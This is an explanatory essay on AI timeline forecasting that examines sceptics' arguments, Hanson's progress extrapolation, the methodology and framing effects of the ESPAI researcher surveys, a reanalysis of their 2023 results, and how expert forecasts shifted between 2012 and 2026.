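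Some of the difficulty isn't technical. On EconTalk he imagined parents sending a 12-year-old to soccer practice in a driverless car that gets stuck. Someone has to decide whether the child may give the car instructions, and whether doing so makes the child the legal driver.

Brooks also argued that physical equipment changes slowly even when better technology exists. The US Air Force planned to keep flying bombers built in the early 1960s until at least 2040. Factories still ran on a type of controller from 1968, and one of its major manufacturers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

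A reader of the essay replied that cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages in less than two decades, and that machine learning had displaced decades of work on computer vision and translation in only five years. The second example is better because it involves software. Brooks himself explained that software spreads faster because releasing it costs next to nothing, so a company like Facebook can release a new feature almost hourly. An AGI that did intellectual work would mostly reach people the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that AI coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" within a few months.

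Companies now run driverless taxis in several American cities, but most cars still need a driver, so Brooks's range for driverless cars remains plausible. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) makes a newer version of Brooks's argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim could be true even if AGI arrived next year, because it is about what happens after a capable system exists.

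### The record of past forecasts

Sceptics had good reason to distrust claims that AGI was close, because people had been making them since the 1950s. In 1983 Hanson, then a physics student, saw impressive AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must soon overtake people, and left for Silicon Valley. He spent nine years in AI research. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150.

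The best-known evidence comes from Armstrong and Sotala, of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. They took a database of 257 predictions about AI, found 95 that gave some sort of date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had put human-level AI about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when it would arrive. They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

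Brooks had relied on this review in 2014, but its comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they had taken it to show whether the person making the prediction was an expert. Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on building general intelligence.

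| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their answers differ. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to give a date more than 75 years away as one 10 to 25 years away.

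Part of the study still holds after the correction. Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, which can't happen with a machine that nobody has built. The experts in their study also disagreed, often by fifty years. AI Impacts points out in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that many of the individual forecasts must therefore be wrong, though the group as a whole might still be informative.

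The record supports long timelines less than it seems to. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if it gave a date before 2012, so someone who said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2200 couldn't have been on the list of failures, however wrong they turn out to be. Published predictions may also come disproportionately from optimists. In a 1970s poll of computer scientists, which the database seems to count as a single prediction, most respondents correctly expected human-level AI to take until after 2014.

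More recent forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake and underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. This makes it harder to argue that AI forecasters are always too optimistic, though the forecasts covered short periods and so don't show that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, writes that caution might have favoured long timelines five or ten years ago, but he isn't sure it still does.

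### Hanson's calculation

Hanson based his forecast on how far AI had already come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written in 2012 after a conference on probability in AI, he guessed that his own area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years. He asked a few others who had been in the field that long, and they roughly agreed and hadn't noticed any acceleration. He concluded that "at current rates of progress" human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

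If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same speed, it takes 20/*f* years in total. An answer of 10% gives 200 years, with 180 remaining, and 5% gives 400 years, with 380 remaining.

Over the next five years he asked more researchers the same question, and their answers appear in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The answers varied widely. Claire Cardie said that language processing had come 20% of the way, which leaves 80 years at that rate. Aaron Dollar said that robotic grasping had come less than 1%, which leaves almost 2,000. Even people in the same subfield disagreed. Henry Kautz put language at 10% in 2016, half of Cardie's figure from three years earlier. In constraint satisfaction, which deals with problems like timetabling, Boi Faltings said machines had passed human level twenty years before. Kautz said they had only matched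 it then but had passed it since, but Francesca Rossi put constraint reasoning at 10%. It isn't clear that they were all measuring the same thing.

The result depends mainly on the assumption of constant speed. If the speed instead rises smoothly, multiplying by *r* every twenty years, the whole journey takes 20 × ln(1 + (*r* − 1)/*f*) / ln *r* years. The table shows how many of those years remain after the first twenty.

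| Change in speed every 20 years | Years left if 5% done | Years left if 10% done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 380 | 180 |
| Half as fast again | 98 | 68 |
| Twice as fast | 68 | 49 |
| Four times as fast | 39 | 30 |

If progress speeds up by only 50% every twenty years, the wait falls from 380 years to 98. With any acceleration, it matters much less whether the experts said 5% or 10%.

Hanson had some grounds for assuming a steady pace, since the first people he asked had seen no acceleration. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with AI Impacts, he also said that progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. If AI advances through many small improvements, its past speed is a reasonable guide to its future speed.

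But the speed of past progress depended on rapid growth in computing power. In the two decades before Hanson's estimate, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If that growth produced 5% of the progress needed, then covering the other 95% in the same way would take 19 more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10^57. An increase that large is physically impossible, and far more than evolution can have needed to produce human brains. This objection is weaker if something other than computing power was holding AI back. If not, the experts' percentages can't be proportional to the work required, and the last 90% may go much faster than the first 10%.

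Some later respondents thought progress was already speeding up. In 2015 David Kelley, an expert on big data, said it had accelerated only in the previous two or three years. In 2016 Kautz and the roboticist Jeff Legault both said it had accelerated in the previous five. By then deep learning had spread through much of the field.

AI Impacts asked a larger group the same kind of question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, and used 107 of the answers. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the results with Hanson's, counting years from 2020 and assuming a constant rate of progress.

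| Group | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| Hanson's experts (about 15) | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38) | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69) | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107) | 36 |

Hanson suggested that his figure was so much higher because he had only asked people with at least twenty years' experience. The survey partly supports him, though only eight of its respondents had that much experience. But experience doesn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. If they were right, someone who started in 1996 was averaging over many slow years that a newcomer had never seen, so the newcomer's answer was the better guide to the current pace.

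## How a survey turns researchers' answers into a year

ESPAI's best-known result is that AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. AI Impacts calculated that year from 1,714 people's answers, and other reasonable ways of asking the question or combining the answers would have produced quite different dates.

### From invitation to answers

AI Impacts invites researchers based on their publications. For the 2023 survey, it collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five leading AI conferences and one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team first offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. More of the group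 offered money replied, so the team then offered $50 to everyone.

The full survey is too long for one person, so each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. In 2023 this left 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. She was replying to some critics who took low numbers like these to mean that most people had skipped the questions. Because the selection is random, the people who got the HLMI question should hold much the same range of views as those who got the automation question.

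### Three points and a curve

Everyone who gets a timing question gives three points on a curve of probability over time. For HLMI, half the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of its arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then discards impossible answers, such as a probability that falls as time passes, and records "never" as 100 million years.

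Three points don't show what a person thinks about all the other years, and the two halves of the sample have given different kinds of answer. To combine them, AI Impacts draws a full curve for each person, using a standard formula called the gamma distribution. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*

Here Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%, *θ* stretches or shrinks the time scale, and *k* sets the shape. When *k* is 1, the yearly chance is constant, as in the earlier examples. When *k* is above 1, the yearly chance rises over time. A computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the person's three points, which means making this sum as small as possible:

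(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 closely fits the views of someone who gave those answers, reaching 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

The last step is to average everyone's curves, one year at a time:

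*A*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The headline date is the year in which *A*(*t*) reaches 50%. In 2023 that was 24 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used the same method for the first ESPAI.

### Why early answers count for more

Suppose a survey has only two respondents, who both think that HLMI has a constant yearly chance of arriving. One has a median of 10 years and the other a median of 100. Their curves are 1 − 2^(−*t*/10) and 1 − 2^(−*t*/100), and the average of the two reaches 50% when

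2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/100) = 1

The average of the two respondents' probabilities reaches 50% after about 26 years, when the first gives an 84% chance that HLMI has arrived and the second gives 16%. The average of their medians is 55 years, more than twice as long.

The averaged curve gives the earlier date because a probability can't go below zero, whereas the average of the medians can rise without limit. If the second respondent's median rose to 1,000 years, their probability for year 26 would fall only from 16% to 2%.

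| Medians of the two respondents | Average of the medians | Averaged curve reaches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 100 years | 55 years | 26 years |
| 5 and 100 years | 52.5 years | 16 years |
| 10 and 1,000 years | 505 years | 49 years |

Cutting the early median by five years moves the result by ten. Adding 900 years to the late one moves it by 23.

Late answers affect the averaged curve more at higher probabilities. If two respondents give medians of 10 and 100 years, the averaged curve reaches 10% after about 3 years but doesn't reach 90% until about year 232, because the second respondent's later forecast lowers the average.

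ESPAI's real data show the same effect at the early end. The averaged curve for 2023 reached 10% in 2027, four years after the survey. Respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 10% gave a median answer of five years, and those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 10%. The published 10% date is earlier than both medians because a minority thought HLMI was very close.

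### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers give inconsistent answers to "In what year will the chance reach 50%?" and "What is the chance by 2043?", even though both questions are about the same curve of probability over time. The table gives the median answers in 2023, which come from Adamczewski.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
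| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

People asked for a year typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while people asked for a probability typically gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years for the first group and after 34 for the second. If AI Impacts had asked only for years, its headline estimate would have been 2040, and if it had asked only for probabilities, 2057.

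The effect also appears outside questions about HLMI. Respondents who had to give a probability put the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 at a median of 50%. When others were asked to name the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave a year before 2043.

Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016, in every prediction question and in their pilot studies. Earlier forecasting research had also found such differences but didn't clearly show which form was more accurate, so the team averaged the two. Averaging is reasonable when nobody knows which form is better, but it makes the published year depend partly on how many people got each form.

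One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, which Sarma and colleagues list among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A respondent who reads "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" can give all three a low probability, while someone asked when the chance will reach 90% has to name a year. Wording can also change what a number means. For example, a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* points out that LEAP has asked its members what share of the panel would choose a given scenario, which isn't the same as the scenario's probability.

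### Every task against every job

The gap between HLMI (2047 in the 2023 survey) and full automation (2116) is much larger. For both questions, respondents were asked to consider what was feasible, not what companies would adopt. If a job is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, yet the researchers' answers put it 69 years later.

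Each person got only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts had split the sample at random, so the two groups can't have differed much in what they believed about AI. The questions must have led the groups to think about AI differently.

The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists several possible explanations without choosing between them. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so respondents who expected a war or another disaster might have given later dates for full automation. This can't explain most of the gap. The full-automation curve was only at 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve had passed 50%. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have needed to expect, on average, about a 60% chance of a disaster large enough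 to prevent full automation by then.

The survey offers some evidence against another possible explanation, that people imagined physical work when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks. Before answering, people in the full-automation group named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and medical practitioners with 56. If they had seen physical work as the main obstacle, more of them would probably have named plumbers or electricians.

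Question order is a better explanation. The full-automation group first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would take even longer to automate, so they had the hardest cases in mind when they reached the main question. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first. The word "occupation" may also make people think about licences, employers and customers, and so predict when machines will be adopted, despite instructions not to. AI Impacts noticed this kind of misreading when it tested the questions. Neither explanation has direct proof, but AI Impacts could test the first by giving some people the full-automation question on its own.

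The 2016 survey had the same gap. Scott Alexander, reviewing it on the blog Slate Star Codex, pointed out that respondents expected AI research to be the last of the listed jobs to be automated, in about 80 years, yet put full automation about 125 years away. He wondered which job could take 40 years longer. Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, concluded that it was hard to argue that AI experts "actually have a strong opinion on this". That seems right, since many respondents had probably never worked out a date and based their answers on whatever the question brought to mind.

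The 2023 survey also repeated the 2016 question about how far each researcher's own area had progressed towards human level. Extrapolating those rates of progress gave a median of 19 years, close to the HLMI answer and far from the answer for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier HLMI date, because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

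### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reran the 2023 calculation with different choices at each step. AI Impacts published the work and recommended the report and the new open-source code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Adamczewski first checked how well the gamma curves matched the answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each person gives three points, so it often can't pass through all of them. In bad cases it fits two points but is far from the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the event happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it not happening by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Adamczewski replaced them with flexible curves that pass through every point, and the averaged result hardly changed.

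The choice of average matters more. Averaging people's years doesn't work because a few "never" answers can determine the result. The mean answer for the year with a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years away, and about four "never" answers would be enough to cause that. An ordinary average of probabilities avoids this problem but changes little when a sceptic gives a much lower probability. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and the average of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 3.2% and 1.0%, but this method breaks down when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

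Adamczewski settled on the median, which takes the middle respondent's probability in each year. If a third person, with a median of 60 years, is added to the earlier example, the median curve is that person's curve. It reaches 50% after 60 years, while the mean curve gets there after 37. The mean curve also reaches 10% earlier, after about 4 years rather than 9, but it reaches 90% later, after about 220 years rather than 200. The ESPAI curves behave similarly at the two ends, with the median reaching low probabilities later than the mean and high probabilities earlier.

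The third change was to treat HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question and pool the answers with equal weight. The table compares the results.

| Question | Curve and average | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Gamma, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation | Gamma, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled | Flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

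(Adamczewski's code gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 50% year moved from 2047 to 2073 mainly because Adamczewski pooled the answers to different questions. When Adamczewski kept the questions apart and changed only the curves and the average, the 50% years stayed very close to the originals. The 80% year changed because Adamczewski used the median, which is unaffected by how far away the latest answers are. A mean would have put the 80% year between 2110 and 2843, instead of at 2103.

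A good argument for pooling is that people otherwise quote whichever date they prefer or have heard of. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation. But the pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between two groups who were probably imagining different things, and it is not obviously closer to what either group believed. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement, and very low confidence in the median, which was chosen partly for convenience.

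A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048. Respondents were even more divided on full automation. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so an average near 50% describes very few of them. The narrow band around the published curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, and it shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree completely. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

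### The people who didn't reply

ESPAI's response rate of 15% was fairly good for a survey of its type. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. AI Impacts mentions a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 that got 4%. We can't tell from these comparisons whether the 85% who didn't respond to ESPAI would have given the same answers.

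For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. The share of industry researchers among those who replied was 61% of their share among those who didn't, and for women the figure was 66%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Few of these differences affect the survey's forecast date, since most of the characteristics had no clear link to forecasts.

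The exception is that people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the average rate. Correcting for this would move the date a little under a year earlier.

Unmeasured differences are harder to rule out. People who find the subject exciting, or who think AGI is close, may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague, though recipients can recognise the organisers' names or follow links to past surveys. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen up to three pages of questions first. But only 7.6% of respondents said they had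 thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have been a large share of the sample. In an FAQ defending her own survey, Grace mostly tests whether worried people inflated the answers about danger, so her checks are only indirect evidence about the dates.

Participation bias is probably a smaller problem than wording. Changing the form of the question moves the HLMI date by 17 years, and only a very unusual set of non-respondents could move it that much.

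### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

Researchers who can build AI systems may still be bad at predicting when those systems will reach a certain level. Grace and colleagues raised this problem in their 2017 paper, citing a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. They gave two reasons to be more optimistic about AI forecasts. Progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and researchers might be able to base forecasts on those trends. The average of many people's guesses also tends to be more accurate than a randomly chosen person's guess.

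Averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, though. One group of researchers named years for HLMI and another named probabilities. Each group had more than 800 members, yet their averages differed by a factor of two. Chance can't explain that difference in groups so large, so at least one of the averages must be well off. Researchers who read the same papers and use the same systems may also share errors that changing a survey's wording can't reveal.

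In both 2016 and 2023, neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on when researchers expected HLMI. Researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

ESPAI respondents answer once, alone and quickly. An alternative is the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of each other's anonymous answers and then revise their own, often several times. Revising lets experts correct careless answers, but seeing the summary also makes their errors less independent. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies about the future of AI.

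Grace says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and this applies especially to the exact years. ESPAI is better at showing change, because AI Impacts repeats almost identical questions in each edition, including the 2024 survey reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. If a question makes people answer ten years too late every time, subtracting one edition's answer from another's largely removes the error. The sample did change in 2023, when AI Impacts added four publication venues to the original two. But respondents from the original two differed from the newcomers by only about three months on HLMI, and by about six years on full automation.

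## What surveys of AI researchers have found, from 2012 to 2026

AI researchers surveyed in 2016, 2019 and 2022 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2060. In an October 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Since then, leaders in AI safety have given 2033, and a broader panel of experts, answering a different question, has given 2050.

The table shows the main results. Its ESPAI dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and its 2012–13 dates come from Müller and Bostrom. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey and published it as *Forecasting AI Progress*.

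| When | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Even odds by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | ESPAI, 352 authors | Every task (HLMI) | 2061 |
| 2016 | ESPAI, part of the same sample | Every occupation (full automation) | 2136 |
| Late 2019 | Conference authors | Every task, or almost every task | 2060 |
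| Summer 2022 | ESPAI, 738 authors | HLMI | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | ESPAI, part of the same sample | Full automation | 2164 |
| October 2023 | ESPAI, 2,778 authors | HLMI | 2047 |
| October 2023 | ESPAI, part of the same sample | Full automation | 2116 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP's experts | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 |

### From 2012 to 2022

Differences in the surveys' standards and samples probably explain why researchers seem to have become more pessimistic between 2012 and 2016. Müller and Bostrom's standard was much easier to meet than ESPAI's. The largest of their four groups came from meetings about AGI, and people who work on AGI have tended to give the earliest dates. The 2016 ESPAI went to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, most of whom worked on something narrower.

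The 2019 survey is a better comparison for the 2016 one, because Zhang and colleagues also recruited authors from machine learning conferences and used a similar definition. The two surveys produced almost the same forecast. The 2019 survey also went back to some of the 2016 respondents, which no other survey in the table did. That group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but its answers give no sign that researchers had started to expect AGI sooner by 2019.

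### Separating drift from revision

Someone who says in 2016 that HLMI is 45 years away, and says the same in 2022, has moved the date from 2061 to 2067 without reconsidering anything. This is calendar drift. To separate it from a real change of mind, we need both the date and the length of the wait:

change in date = time between surveys + change in the wait

ESPAI's wait for HLMI was 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022 the date therefore changed by 6 − 8 = −2 years, from 2061 to 2059. Between 2022 and 2023 it changed by 1 − 13 = −12 years. (The published paper gives changes of one year and 13 years, because it puts the 2022 forecast at 2060.)

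| Between | Wait for HLMI | Date of HLMI | Wait for full automation | Date of full automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 and 2022 | 8 years shorter | 1–2 years earlier | 22 years longer | 28 years later |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 years shorter | 12–13 years earlier | 49 years shorter | 48 years earlier |

Whether the expected wait or the expected date better measures revision depends on what people should learn from a few years without HLMI. A researcher in 2016 might have expected HLMI in 2061 because a steady trend in computing power would reach some threshold then. If the trend stayed on course, six years without HLMI would be no reason to change the date, and any change would be a revision.

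But suppose the researcher thought HLMI had the same chance of arriving each year. After six years without it, the wait would still be 45 years, and the forecast date would move to 2067. If the researcher instead said 2060 in 2022, that would bring the forecast forward by seven years, though the published date had hardly moved. By this standard, opinion did shift between 2016 and 2022, by a little over a year for each year that passed.

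Researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023 by either measure. The two surveys were about 15 months apart, so the forecasts moved earlier by roughly ten years per year. In the period before, the rate was less than a year and a half per year, even by the measure that shows the larger change.

The forecasts for full automation are harder to interpret. Their date first moved 28 years later, while the date for HLMI moved slightly earlier, and then it moved 48 years earlier. These changes are large in large part because the probability of full automation rises slowly over time. In Adamczewski's calculation from the 2023 answers, the probability of HLMI took 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, while the probability of full automation took 59. The same change in respondents' probabilities therefore moves the date of full automation almost four times as far. By this rough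 measure, the 48-year shift for full automation and the 13-year shift for HLMI reflect about the same change of opinion. The earlier 28-year shift also seems to reflect a smaller change of opinion than its size suggests, and some of it may be noise.

Both of ESPAI's questions asked only about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as needing economic deployment as well as capability, and if the survey had asked about deployment, it would be natural for the two dates to move separately.

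### What changed in 2023

The fall in the HLMI date is very unlikely to be chance. The survey team compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who were asked to name a year. If opinion hadn't changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 10,000 times. For full automation, the figure was about once in 200.

A change in wording can't explain the fall either, since the team asked the same questions in both years. The later of the two 2023 averages, from people asked to give probabilities, was 34 years, still less than the 2022 average of 37 years for both forms of the question combined. The four publication venues added in 2023 didn't make much difference either.

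The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, compared with a 13-year fall for the 50% date, but it had much less room to move. Both waits shortened by broadly similar proportions. The wait for a 10% chance fell by 43%, from seven years to four, and the wait for a 50% chance fell by 35%.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry, writing a good high school history essay and assembling LEGO from instructions. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Respondents already expected most of these tasks to be feasible soon, and in 2023 they gave 33 of the full list of 39 at least an even chance within ten years.

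Of the 18 tasks that the team compared with the 2016 survey, however, 15 had later forecast dates, partly because of calendar drift again. A survey in October 2023 can't produce a forecast date in 2021, so any task that respondents in 2016 expected by 2021 could only move later. The team kept tasks on the list whether or not it thought AI could already do them.

This kind of drift explains forecasts about jobs less easily, because their dates were further away. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers sooner than respondents had in 2022. The dates for the first three jobs were still later than in the 2016 survey, and only the date for AI researchers was earlier. That exception matters to anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development, because that process would start with automating AI research.

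It is less clear that respondents had noticed progress accelerating in their own areas. The share who said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If that experience had driven the new forecasts, the share would probably have risen by more than four points between 2022 and 2023. A more likely cause is something that researchers in every area could see, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between those two surveys.

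### From human level to superintelligence

ESPAI asks how likely superintelligence is within a given time after HLMI, rather than asking directly for its date. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. In 2016 the figures were 10% and 50%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 10% and 75%, though their survey used a less demanding definition of HLMI.

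If HLMI arrives in 2047, the 2023 answers imply a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2077. A straight line between the two points puts even odds at about 2071, which is about 48 years after the survey and well short of a century. This estimate is rough because it treats the group's median date for HLMI as certain and combines answers from different questions.

Many respondents thought the step could be much quicker. The survey team described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will improve itself and other technology, making progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was an "even chance" that this was broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of technology within two years of HLMI, rising to 80% within thirty years. The time limits differ, but a researcher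 who gives even odds to a more than tenfold acceleration within five years would need a good reason to give only 20% to a dramatic one within two.

### The 2024 survey

The newest ESPAI is the 2024 edition, which AI Impacts calls *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", indicates another move towards earlier dates, but the announcement doesn't give a new year for HLMI or full automation. It also describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 people who answered in 2023.

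The survey results came out slowly. In July, AlexChalk (2025) asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for something more recent than the 2023 survey, and Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results weren't available yet. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated 2047 as the latest result from a large survey. People who quote 2047 as the current opinion of AI researchers are quoting answers from the autumn of 2023, and even the 2024 answers are about two years old.

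### LEAP's panel

ESPAI recruits a new sample each time, so its average can change just because different people reply. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with LEAP by surveying the same people repeatedly, usually every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose authors include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel includes economists as well as AI scientists, so its definition of "expert" is broader than ESPAI's. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, which lets it compare the three groups.

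The AGI question described at the start comes from the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

Allowing for the other 20% gives a later date for even odds. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance, *c*, satisfies

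0.8 × *c* = 0.5

so *c* has to be 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Halfway between them is 2057 or 2058, and since curves like this usually flatten as they rise, about 2057 is a reasonable estimate. The same method gives a one in four chance by about 2042. If the superforecasters' curve has a similar shape, their even-odds year is about 2054.

The gap between ESPAI's 2047 and LEAP's 2057 does not show that experts moved their forecasts ten years later. ESPAI's HLMI question assumed no major disruption to science, whereas LEAP's missing 20% includes wars and other disasters that might prevent such AI. The fairest LEAP figure for comparison is therefore somewhere between 2050 and 2057. LEAP's definition is also harder to meet in one way, because AI must beat very good professionals, and easier in another, because it leaves out physical work. Even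 so, LEAP's experts had seen two and a half more years of progress than ESPAI's 2023 respondents and still gave a slightly later date.

One possible reason is that the LEAP question depends on the panel agreeing that AGI exists. AGI might exist for several years before most members accepted that it met the definition, or they might never agree. The question also assumes that the panel will still exist in the 2090s. A respondent who takes the question literally should give a later date, and a lower probability, than for the arrival of AGI itself.

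### Votes and probabilities

The institute asks about agreement because nobody can settle objectively whether AGI exists or whether progress has been "rapid". It can check predictions of what the panel will decide, so it can reward people for being right. In 2025 this method led the institute to misreport one of the first results.

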